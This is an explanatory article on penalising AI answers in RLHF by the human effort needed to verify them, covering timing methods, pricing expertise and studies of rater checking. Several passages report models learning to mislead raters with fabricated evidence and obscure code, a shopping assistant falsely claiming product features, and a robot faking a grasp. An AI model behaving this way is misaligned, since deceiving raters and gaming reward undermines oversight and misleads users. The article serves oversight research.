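# Charging AI outputs for the rater effort needed to verify them

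## What it means to charge an answer for its checking cost

In the last stage of training an AI language model, developers usually have people, called raters, compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. The developers then adjust the model to give more answers like those. Often a rater can't tell at a glance whether an answer is correct. An answer about tax may rest on a statute, a proof may run to thirty pages, and a program may have one bad line among four hundred. The amount of work the rater must do depends a good deal on the answer's support, meaning whatever it includes so that someone can check it, such as a quotation, citation, derivation or test.

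Charging an answer for its checking cost means subtracting the effort a rater needs to verify it from the answer's score. Of two equally good answers, the one that is easier to check gets the higher score, so a model trained on these scores should learn to give answers that are easier to check. No published training run appears to have subtracted measured human checking time from a reward, so the case for the charge rests on reasoning about how such training works and on experiments with related methods.

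### From ratings to reward

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the loop in its simplest form. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. From many such picks, the system fits a reward function, the scoring rule that best explains the person's choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot by trial and error to score higher on that rule. The backflip took about 900 picks and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. Scoring all 70 hours by hand would have taken far more of the person's time, so the learned reward function does the scoring instead.

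With language models, developers call that learned scorer a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard mathematics (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the reward model fits

P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, a gap of one point about 73 percent. Training then raises the expected score while a penalty holds the model near its starting behaviour. In the ideal solution each answer's original probability gets multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Now imagine that raters have a weakness for confident footnotes, worth half a point on the score of any answer that has them. At β = 3, an answer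 with footnotes becomes about four and a half times as likely as before, relative to an otherwise identical answer without them. Nobody has to intend this.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that are easily conflated in RLHF: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time believes it is correct, and what the reward model predicts about the rater. Training directly optimizes only the prediction. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and gave raters three minutes per answer and ten per program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

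Raters spent at least as much time checking the trained model's work as the untrained model's. They used their full three minutes on the questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But they found the trained model's fabricated evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped reading the code and relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs passed. These models had about 7 billion parameters, small even then, and the programming reward only imitated raters, by running two simple tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled raters far less and became more accurate, which points to the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause.

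Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a starker version in a shopping assistant trained on users' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 20.9 percent of the time before this training and 84.5 percent after.

Evaluators had trouble checking a model's behavior as early as OpenAI's 2017 experiments, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth. A charge for checking cost would give the model part of the job of making its outputs easier to check.

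### The formula

Designers of question-answering systems have also made answers easier to check by specifying what form the supporting evidence must take. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had their model collect passages from web pages so that raters could judge factual accuracy without doing their own research. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, required exact quotations, since a link to a whole page leaves the rater to find the relevant line. But neither system's reward included a term for the rater's effort. The models learned to supply whatever quotations raters liked, whether those were well placed or just impressive. Nakano and colleagues say that their procedure gives models a reason to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing.

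The charge puts effort into the score explicitly:

reward = value − λ × checking cost

An answer's value is its score before anything is deducted for checking. Its checking cost is the time, expertise and steps a rater needs to judge, with a stated accuracy, whether the answer or a claim in it is correct. The charge is the checking cost multiplied by λ (lambda), the amount of value deducted per unit of checking cost.

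Take a question about how much of a city's water leaks away before it reaches a tap. Two answers both give the correct figure, 18 percent, and both have a value of 0.80. One quotes the sentence from the utility's annual report, with the page number. The other links to the report, which is 40 pages long. Say a rater needs one minute to confirm the quotation and twelve to find the same sentence through the link, and set λ at 0.01 per minute. (All these numbers are invented.)

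| Support | Value | Minutes to check | Charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Link to a 40-page report | 0.80 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

With λ at zero, the answers tie, so the score doesn't reward the model for including the quotation. With λ at 0.01, the answer with the link could still win, but only if it were better by more than 0.11, perhaps because it explained how the utility estimates leaks. With λ at 0.05, it would have to be better by more than 0.55, which few answers are. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much quality to give up for an easier check.

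When two answers to the same question compete, the charge separates them only by the difference in their checking time. Some checking time is unavoidable however an answer is phrased, and it cancels out because both answers require it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorts tasks by how checking compares with solving. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out, and a claim that some new diet is good for people takes years to check. Wei also points out that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests can make a slow check quick. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends asking a model for an answer together with a way of verifying it. Charging for checking time is a way to train models to give such answers.

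Subtracting a penalty from a learned reward is not unusual. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty against sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs. They set its size by requiring that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than it did before training. There is no similarly natural requirement for setting the size of a penalty on rater effort.

### What counts as checking cost

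The time needed to check an answer depends on who checks it, so the checking cost has to account for expertise as well as time. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *Managing Verification Debt* that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all.

Steps are the separate things a rater must do. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists the steps for a scientific paper: finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering assumptions the author left unstated, checking that the evidence bears on the claim, judging the methods, and keeping track of the limitations. It makes sense to count steps as well as minutes, since each step is another point where a rater can make a mistake or give up. The definition also needs its clause about accuracy, because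 without it the check that takes the least effort would be a guess.

Checking cost is different from length, though people easily confuse the two. In the water example, the answer with the quotation is longer but takes much less effort to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi note more generally that a brief reply can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be straightforward to check. A penalty on word count would therefore often favor answers that are harder to check.

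Ease of reading is more closely related to ease of checking. The tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were hard to check because they were hard to read. But prose can read well and still be hard to check. Ma argues that an ordinary research paper orders its argument to suit the narrative and leaves out the explicit links between claims and evidence, which every reviewer then has to rebuild.

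The most damaging mistake is to confuse being easy to check with being persuasive. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Citations can have the same effect. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how users compare AI systems that search the web, found that users favoured answers with more citations, and *SciArena* (2025) adds that those users could be swayed by citations that did not support the claims next to them. The researchers who judged answers in *SciArena* favoured citations that did support the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé et al., 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons, in which the judges could open the cited sources. An answer with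 more citations than its rival (by one standard deviation) was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The two groups differed in training and in the questions they asked, so the contrast doesn't isolate a cause, but it does show that a rater's preference for citations is not a reliable measure of how long they take to check. Fast approval isn't a reliable measure either, because persuaded raters also approve quickly, and misplaced trust is the main way the charge could backfire.

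Menick and colleagues wanted quotations to help "the user or data rater", as if the two had the same needs, and often they do. Quotations can save users a lot of time, because an author (or a model) organises the support once while, as Ma observes, every later reader has to check it again. If a thousand users check the figure for leaking water, the quotation saves them about 183 hours in total. But training would measure only the rater's effort. A rater with a journal subscription can confirm a quotation from a paywalled article in a minute, while a user without one can't confirm it at all. If the raters are specialists, the model may learn to give support that only specialists can check quickly.

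### Checks that people could make but cannot afford

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks limited human time is a more central problem in supervising AI than outputs no human could understand, which much of the discussion concerns. An AI system takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them with enough time, but they can't spend that long on each. For example, before judging whether a software change written by an AI agent is good or harmful, a reviewer has to understand part of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change. On this view, oversight is a trade-off between quality and human time. Developers choose how much time to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem they will catch. Better methods improve the quality of oversight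 for the same amount of time.

A hundred hours of rater time covers 6,000 one-minute checks but only 500 twelve-minute ones. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons for *WebGPT*, and spending ten more minutes on each would have added nearly 3,600 hours of work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build the same constraint into a model of the whole economy. They write the cost of verifying a task as

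c = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t the time until the truth about the outcome shows itself, and S the expert's experience. People can afford to verify the task only if c is below a budget B, the most anyone will pay for the check. Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more than B to verify fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a financial reason to deploy the AI anyway. Better experts don't necessarily help. If doubling experience triples the wage, verification costs half as much again.

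The formula is a theoretical assumption rather than an estimate from data, and its t includes waiting as well as the rater's working time. Verifying the new diet might take a few days of work spread over years, and a charge based on the minutes a rater spends would miss most of that time. Still, the formula shows what the charge could achieve. If training teaches an AI to give support that people can check faster, the checking cost of some outputs would drop from above B to below it.

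*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls verification "the expensive step" in mathematics, because AI now produces papers faster than referees can read them. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem when, a month later, the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts, some of which it later revised or withdrew.

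Replacing human raters with AI judges reduces the shortage but doesn't end it. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. The strongest judge got 69.7 percent of the hard cases right and cost about $100 to run once over the full test set, while the best judge costing under $3 got 57.0 percent right. This cost matters because reinforcement learning can call a judge millions of times.

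*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out three requirements for any verification method. It should be sound, use few resources, and stay sound when a model trains hard against it. Human raters don't meet the third requirement, and reducing the effort each check takes doesn't fix that by itself, though it may let them check more thoroughly within the same budget.

Shlegeris also raises the possibility that larger models learn more from each rating, which would weaken the case for the charge. If so, developers might do best to buy far fewer ratings and spend far more on each, and a twelve-minute check during training would no longer seem expensive. But users who later have to check the answers themselves would still need just as much time.

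## Timing how long a person needs to check an answer

The checking times in the water example are made up. To charge real answers, developers would have to time people checking them, and the results depend a good deal on choices the developers make beforehand.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 people as they checked AI answers to 480 questions against the sources the answers cited. They faced most of the decisions that go into a timing study.

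### What to time and what to ask

Worledge and colleagues timed one sentence at a time because they were thinking of users who want to check part of an answer. Other researchers have used larger units. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people each checked several claims in a news article. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts took 109 minutes on average to review a whole piece of work.

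Checking times for individual sentences are easy to compare, but adding them up can be misleading. Worledge and colleagues timed only sentences with citations, so an answer with many uncited sentences looked quick to check. If developers based a charge on the sum of these times, a model could lower the charge by leaving out citations. Timing the whole answer is safer, as long as the rater must judge every claim in it, cited or not.

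Researchers should also list the claims in advance. Participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* could add their own claims to those an AI tool had picked out, and they submitted from 4 to 11 verdicts each. Some of that difference comes from how thorough each person chose to be rather than how hard the article was to check.

The time needed also depends on the question the rater must answer. Worledge and colleagues asked whether the cited sources together supported everything in the sentence. A rater can answer that without checking whether the sources are right, which the researchers assumed. Deciding whether the sentence is true could take much longer.

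Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found in trial runs for *Show me the evidence* how much the wording of the question matters. They gave people a claim, an AI system's verdict on it with an explanation, and two documents of evidence. When asked whether the claim was true or false, people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. They paid more attention to it after the researchers added a time limit and instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Timing people would therefore have measured different work before and after the change. To set the charge, raters should be timed on whether the answer is correct, since that is the question their verdict answers.

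### Running the clock

Worledge and colleagues had annotators read the whole answer and rate its fluency and usefulness before any timing began. The timer started when annotators moved on to check a sentence against its sources and stopped when they submitted a yes or no, so the recorded times exclude the first reading. Other researchers start the timer when the page loads, which includes that reading. Either choice can work if it is the same for all answers, but including reading time makes the charge partly a penalty on length.

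People also read at different speeds. To correct for this, Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same annotator's average on quoted answers, which consist mostly of exact quotations from the sources:

relative time = time on this sentence ÷ the rater's own average time on sentences from quoted answers

Suppose a fast rater checks sentence A and a slow rater checks sentence B, with these invented times:

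| Rater | Average on quoted answers | Sentence | Time taken | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 seconds | A | 30 seconds | 1.5 |
| Slow | 40 seconds | B | 48 seconds | 1.2 |

B took longer to check, but A is probably harder. A took the fast rater 50% longer than a quoted sentence usually does, while B took the slow rater only 20% longer. Multiplying each ratio by a typical time for quoted sentences converts it into a charge in units of time. At 30 seconds, the average of these two raters' usual times, the charge is 45 seconds for A and 36 seconds for B.

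Practice makes this harder because raters speed up as they go. Suppose a rater takes 40 seconds per quoted sentence in the first hour and 20 in the second, and sees all the paraphrased sentences in the second hour, at 40 seconds each. Paraphrases take twice as long as quotations checked in the same hour, but dividing by the overall quotation average of 30 seconds gives a ratio of only 1.33. Worledge and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing the kinds of answer within each session. When they tested two more systems in a later batch, they had annotators check quoted answers again for a fresh baseline. They also ensured that nobody checked two kinds of answer to the same question, since the second would have gone faster. *GDPval* counts only the first time each expert graded a given task, perhaps for a similar reason.

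Averages of ratios can mislead as well. If a new kind of support lengthens a short check from 10 seconds to 15 and shortens a long one from 100 to 80, the ratios of new time to old are 1.5 and 0.8. Their average is 1.15, which makes checking look 15 percent slower, but the two checks together take 95 seconds instead of 110, about 14 percent less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a working paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends dividing one average time by the other, which gives the same result as comparing totals. That suits a developer with a fixed number of rater hours.

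### Time limits and abandoned checks

Warren and colleagues gave participants five minutes per claim. When time ran out, the evidence and the explanation disappeared and the participant had to decide. A verdict given at that point may be a guess, so five minutes is only a lower bound on how long the check would have taken.

A tight time limit can completely hide differences in how long answers take to check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for instance, raters used their full three minutes whichever model had answered the question. One model's answers might have needed four minutes and the other's ten, but the recorded time would have been three minutes for both. Under a very short limit, it makes more sense to compare raters' accuracy, as in an experiment that gave people 45 seconds to check each mathematics solution.

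People also sometimes give up before reaching a verdict. Participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* investigated 156 claims but submitted 133 verdicts, so at least 23 claims never got one. If people tend to give up on the hard claims, dropping these cases makes checking look faster than it is.

Suppose five raters check an answer with a limit of five minutes. Three finish, in two, three and four minutes, and two run out of time. The average over those who finished is three minutes. Counting the other two as five minutes each raises it to 3.8, which is still too low. The median is four minutes however long those two would have needed. If more than half of the raters run out of time, the median is unknown too, and the researchers need a longer limit.

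Some recorded times are too long because the rater stopped to do something else. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, point out that people doing small paid tasks online often switch between tasks or leave one open. Worledge and colleagues asked their annotators not to multitask and dropped those who clicked through too quickly.

### Why the clock is not enough

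Lijo imagines two analysts given the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One takes 34 minutes to check the draft against the filings and fix two wrong figures. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. If developers charged for raw time, the careless analyst would make this draft look quick to check.

This is why the definition of checking cost includes a stated accuracy. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory that shows how much difference the accuracy makes. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

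s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find the error. Turned around, the formula gives the time needed to reach a chosen chance s of finding the error:

V = κ × ln(1 / (1 − s))

With κ at five minutes, a rater checking a draft needs about 3.5 minutes for an even chance of finding the error, 11.5 minutes for a 90 percent chance and 23 minutes for 99 percent. Support that halves κ halves the time at every level of accuracy, and the charge should reward this kind of saving. If a rater becomes less careful, the time falls but κ stays the same.

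The formula assumes that the rater searches steadily with no idea where the error is. Lijo notes that some of its results fail when detection follows a different curve. The formula also assumes that enough searching will always find the error, which isn't true if the rater lacks the expertise to recognize it.

In an experiment with AI reviewers rather than people, Lijo gave reviewers the same drafts but told some of them that errors were a tenth as common as they really were. Those reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than reviewers who knew the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none for the reviewers who knew the true rate.

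Researchers can directly measure how long people need to reach a given accuracy. Cheng and colleagues did so for ten common online tasks, such as labeling an image or correcting a word. They gave each worker several time limits in random order, disabled the task when the time ran out and recorded how often the answers were wrong. Then they fitted a curve of error rate against time and found the time at which errors fell to 10 percent. Workers who had to find a spelling mistake needed 5.5 seconds to reach that rate but took 10.9 seconds when they had no limit, so timing them without a limit would have roughly doubled the estimate.

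The same method could work for AI answers. Researchers would put errors into some answers, vary the time limit and measure how long raters need to catch, say, nine errors in ten. Cheng and colleagues recommend at least seven time limits and ten workers, or about 70 checks. That is too many to run on every answer during training, but would be practical for comparing a few kinds of support.

Raters have to meet the accuracy target on wrong answers and correct ones separately. If 70 percent of the answers are correct, a rater who approves everything without reading is right 70 percent of the time and spends no time checking. Raters may never reach the target for some answers, however long they have. Those answers have no finite checking time at that accuracy, so developers would need a separate rule for them.

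### From quotation to free synthesis

Worledge and colleagues studied how checking time changes as an answer moves further from the wording of its sources. They compared five kinds of answer, all based on the same quotations for a given question. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote the quoted answer and rewrote it to make the three looser kinds. The researchers also tested two other systems. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google tool then found citations for what it had written. The other was Google's Gemini as it stood in August and September 2024.

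| Kind of answer | What it does with the sources | Average words | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw extracts | Lists passages from the sources | 236 | – |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few words | 57 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations and keeps all their content | 60 | 1.33 |
| Condensed | Drops details and draws conclusions, but adds no claims | 33 | 1.90 |
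| Free synthesis | May add claims that the sources don't contain | 38 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | Free synthesis | 34 | 3.14 |
| Gemini | Free synthesis or close to it | 48 | 1.00 |

Paraphrasing a quoted answer added more than 40 percent to the time needed to check a sentence, even though the content was the same. GPT-4 sentences with citations added afterwards took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. They had more citations to open, which may explain part of the difference. But Gemini's sentences, which never had more than one citation each, still took longer to check than any of the five kinds that Worledge and colleagues built themselves. Unsupported sentences took longer to check than supported ones, and freer answers contained more of them, but that wasn't the main reason either, because freer answers were still slower to check when the researchers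 counted only sentences that their citations fully supported.

The study's instructions told annotators to trust that every quotation matched its source word for word, so they only had to make sure it wasn't out of context. This made quotations faster to check, and it was reasonable because software had matched them to the sources. If a model in training can invent or alter quotations, either software or the rater has to compare the wording first, and quotations take longer to check if the rater does it.

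The annotators rated freer answers as more useful, by as much as 200 percent between the raw extracts and the freest syntheses. The ratings measured whether an answer seemed to address the question concisely and in a suitable style, not whether it was correct.

One test question is whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations. They describe the first film and its director, Enrique Dawi, as Argentine, the second film as British, German and Hungarian, and its director, Reg Traviss, as British. The quotations never answer the question itself. The condensed answer is no, with both directors and their nationalities given in a single sentence.

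Most users would prefer the condensed answer, but it takes the rater more work to check. Its one sentence combines facts from three citations, and it omits the quotation that identifies Dawi as Argentine. The quotation it cites instead identifies only the film as Argentine, so a careful rater has to notice the gap and look for Dawi's nationality elsewhere in the source. Worledge and colleagues looked at 40 quoted answers that had scored low on usefulness for this type of question, and about half had the same fault of giving the facts without the conclusion.

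The example also shows why the choice of unit matters. If the condensed sentence took twice as long to check as each of the four quotations, the whole answer would still take half as long. Worledge and colleagues also timed complete answers in which every sentence had a citation. Condensed answers and free syntheses took at least as long to check as quoted answers, although they had far fewer words. These results are noisier, and those with citations throughout may have been the easiest of the free syntheses to check.

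This means that a more useful answer can take more effort to check. A high charge for effort would push a model toward quoted answers, including ones like the four quotations about the films. The ideal answer would state its conclusion and then quote the evidence for it. Worledge and colleagues propose something close to this, with the most important information quoted and the rest written more freely.

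### Links, passages and explanations

A year earlier, *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of support, a method called SymGen. A model writes about a table of data and links each number in the text to the cell it came from, so a reader who points at a number sees that cell in the table.

Sixty people each checked four summaries of basketball games, two with links and two without. Each summary had an even chance of containing a mistake. The timer ran from when the page loaded until the person decided whether the summary matched the table. Participants did three practice rounds first and earned more for correct verdicts.

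| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Confidence in the verdict (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

The links saved about 31 seconds, or a fifth of the time, and people were just as likely to spot mistakes with them as without. This result is therefore closer to a true fall in checking effort than the one from Worledge and colleagues, who treated annotators' judgments as the standard and so couldn't measure how often the annotators were wrong. But links expose the mistakes in these summaries well, because the researchers made each one by swapping a link for a link to another cell with a similar value. Anyone who pointed at the wrong number would see that it came from the wrong place. The links might not have made mistakes in the surrounding words, such as a wrong account of how a team won, any easier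 to find.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their citation accuracy figures don't describe current systems. Their timings are less outdated because they depend mostly on how people read and compare text.

More recent studies also find that people check answers faster when they have better support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People who had the full article took 45.8 seconds per answer, those who had three relevant paragraphs took 33.0 seconds, and those who had an AI-written explanation took 25.4 seconds. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the key facts in an answer cut the average checking time from 62.38 to 47.26 seconds.

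The times from Irons and colleagues include only correct judgments, whereas a developer also pays for raters' mistaken ones. They also exclude articles that people finished in under 30 seconds or judged without opening the support. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring real checking, but it raises the averages. The people given paragraphs or explanations couldn't open the full article. In ordinary use, a rater who found the paragraphs insufficient would open it and take longer than 33 seconds.

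The 25.4 seconds isn't a saving at equal accuracy, because people who read the explanations caught fewer of the wrong answers. People who used the paragraphs were about as accurate overall as people with the full article, so more of the time they saved was probably a real reduction in the time needed to check an answer.

### Asking raters how hard it was

Two checks that take equally long may differ in how tiring they are. The usual measure of this is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration.

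Workload questionnaire results don't always match measured times. In the study by Irons and colleagues, workload on a scale from 0 to 20 averaged 11.6 with the full article, 9.7 with the paragraphs and 9.5 with the explanations. The questionnaire showed that the full article was harder work but couldn't distinguish between the other two, although one took 7.6 seconds longer per answer. Cheng and colleagues also found that the questionnaire was poor at distinguishing between easy tasks. People also use rating scales differently, so one person may give a 12 where another would give an 8.

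Developers can convert minutes into money by multiplying them by a wage, but nobody knows what half a point on a rating of ease is worth. People who trust an answer too much may also find it easy to check because they have hardly checked it, so a charge based on how hard checking felt would have the same weakness as one based on raw time.

Rankings avoid some of these problems. Cheng and colleagues asked workers to rank tasks by difficulty and used the ranking as the standard for judging other measures. Raters who compare two AI answers could also say which was harder to check, with little extra effort. Their choices would give only an order, but developers could use it to catch timings that look wrong, such as a short time for an answer that most raters found hard.

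In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated the mental load of 34 finance professionals who valued a company with the help of GPT-4o. Repeated questionnaires would have disrupted the work and couldn't have shown how load changed from moment to moment. The researchers instead used signs in the chat transcripts, such as how often the conversation jumped between parts of the task. They separated the load that comes from the task itself from the load that comes from how information is presented. Poor presentation was about three times as strongly linked to lower-quality work as task difficulty was.

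That distinction fits the purpose of the charge, since a model can change how it presents an answer but not how hard the question is. But Lepine and colleagues stress that their estimates only indirectly measure mental load. Valuing a company also differs from checking someone else's answer, so before using such an estimate in a charge, developers would need to show that it predicts how long raters take or how many errors they miss.

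## Pricing expertise and checking steps, and predicting the total cost

A minute of a tax specialist's time costs a developer more than a minute of a generalist's, and a timer records both as one minute. To charge for expertise and steps as well as time, developers need a single unit for all three. Money is the obvious choice because developers already pay raters by the hour:

checking cost = minutes × the checker's wage per minute + steps × price per step

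A step is something like opening a source or running a test. If several people share a check, their costs add up.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a small firm can deduct the cost of a van from its taxes, and two answers reach the same correct conclusion. One argues from court decisions, and a tax specialist can check it in 10 minutes. The other goes through the tax authority's public guidance, and a generalist can check it in 30. Say the specialist earns $120 an hour, the generalist earns $24, and each source they open adds 25 cents. (These numbers are invented.)

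| Answer | Checker | Minutes | Cost of time | Sources opened | Cost of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | Specialist | 10 | $20.00 | 2 | $0.50 | $20.50 |
| Public guidance | Generalist | 30 | $12.00 | 8 | $2.00 | $14.00 |

The specialist who checks the answer from court decisions needs a third of the time that a generalist needs for the one from public guidance, but earns five times as much. A charge on minutes alone would therefore favor the answer from court decisions, while a charge in dollars favors the one from public guidance. The wage estimate matters because a dollar charge would also favor the answer from court decisions if specialists earned less than $81 an hour.

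Better support can also move work from the specialist to the generalist. If the first answer quoted the key passages from each decision, a generalist might spend 10 minutes confirming the quotations and the specialist 3 minutes judging whether the cases apply. The check would then take 13 minutes instead of 10 but cost $10.50, about half as much as before.

### What the wage and the price per step should cover

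OpenAI priced the expert reviews for *GDPval* at the median wage for each expert's occupation. The reviews averaged 109 minutes and cost about $86 each. The researchers think this probably understates the true cost, because the experts they recruited were unusually experienced.

They then estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries a model first and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

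expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task unaided

Here w is how often reviewers rated the model's work above a human professional's. An expert working alone took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, was about 90 times faster and had a w of 39 percent. But with the time for reviewing and redoing work included, using GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. By the same formula, halving the review time would raise that to about 1.3.

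An expert's wage is a poor guide to the cost of their time when no more hours are available. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) considers a field of mathematics in which experts have *H* hours of reading time and need *a* hours to audit one claim. They can audit *H/a* claims, however many an AI produces, so 1,000 hours at five hours per audit covers 200 claims. Software can check a formal proof line by line, and engineers have reduced the material left for experts, in one case by a factor of 379, but experts must still review the rest. If 2,000 claims are waiting, each audit leaves another claim unaudited. The price of an expert's minute should reflect the loss from not auditing that other claim, which may be much greater than the wage.

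The price per step should cover only costs that aren't in the timed minutes, which already include the time spent opening a source. Such a cost could be a subscription fee, the computing cost of a test or the added risk of a mistake. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the instructions counted a missed error as 600 minutes of later work. If each extra source adds a one in a thousand chance of missing an error, the step adds an expected 0.6 minutes of later work, or 24 cents of the generalist's time.

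Developers should count the steps a check requires, which may be more than the rater took. When Lijo told reviewers to expect errors 3 percent of the time and the true rate was 30 percent, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Counting only the steps taken would have made those drafts look almost effortless to check. The misinformed reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors they let through added 135 minutes per draft later. Across the whole experiment, all 16 missed errors came from reviews in which the reviewer never looked at a line that would have exposed the error. Reviewers did look at such a line in 20 reviews, and they corrected the error in all of them.

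### When a generalist can't check the claim

A generalist may spend a 40-hour week reading a proof in algebraic geometry and be no closer to knowing whether it is correct. At $24 an hour, the formula would give a verification cost of $960, even though nobody would have verified the proof.

Sometimes the checker has no access to the evidence. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge an AI's answers about images they couldn't see, as a blind user must. In one example, the AI concludes that a photo shows a scene at noon and mentions shadows and a clock on a building. The right answer is afternoon, but the explanation doesn't give the time on the clock, so rereading it doesn't help. Participants became 11.1 percentage points more accurate when they also saw scores that the researchers had computed with the help of an AI that could see the image,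 though they couldn't check those scores either.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid test claims with known verdicts among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of these correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24 percent of the planted errors.

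The researchers then had AI agents check the same claims. When an agent disagreed with the recorded verdict, it submitted its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. Over four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9 percent. The specialists got both a second look and better evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that with good support, people can correctly judge claims they would otherwise get wrong.

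It may be harder to notice when raters have nearly the right expertise, because they still reach a verdict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts from neighboring areas dropped their own assessment for a model's significantly more often than experts on the exact topic did. Their time may be cheaper, but some of their verdicts come from deferring to the model.

Developers should therefore test which kinds of checker can reach the required accuracy on each type of claim, and use the cost of the cheapest kind that can. If a generalist can't judge the argument from court decisions, checking that argument costs the specialist's $20.50, even if a generalist would approve it for $5.

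If nobody can check an answer with the required accuracy, developers could leave it out of this part of training or give it a fixed charge. That charge would have to be higher than the charge for any answer that people can check. Otherwise a model could lower its charge by making a laborious check impossible, for instance by leaving out the data behind a calculation.

### Predicting the cost from features of the answer

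Developers can't time people checking all the millions of answers in a training run, so they would have to time a sample and predict the cost of the rest from features that software can measure. The reward would include this predicted cost, so the model could increase its reward by lowering the prediction without making the answer any easier to check. Some training experiments have used simpler stand-ins for this prediction, such as a small verifier or a limit on the length of citations.

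The simplest prediction is reading time, the word count divided by a typical reading speed. At 240 words a minute, a 480-word answer takes two minutes. A model can lower this number by expressing the same content in fewer, harder words.

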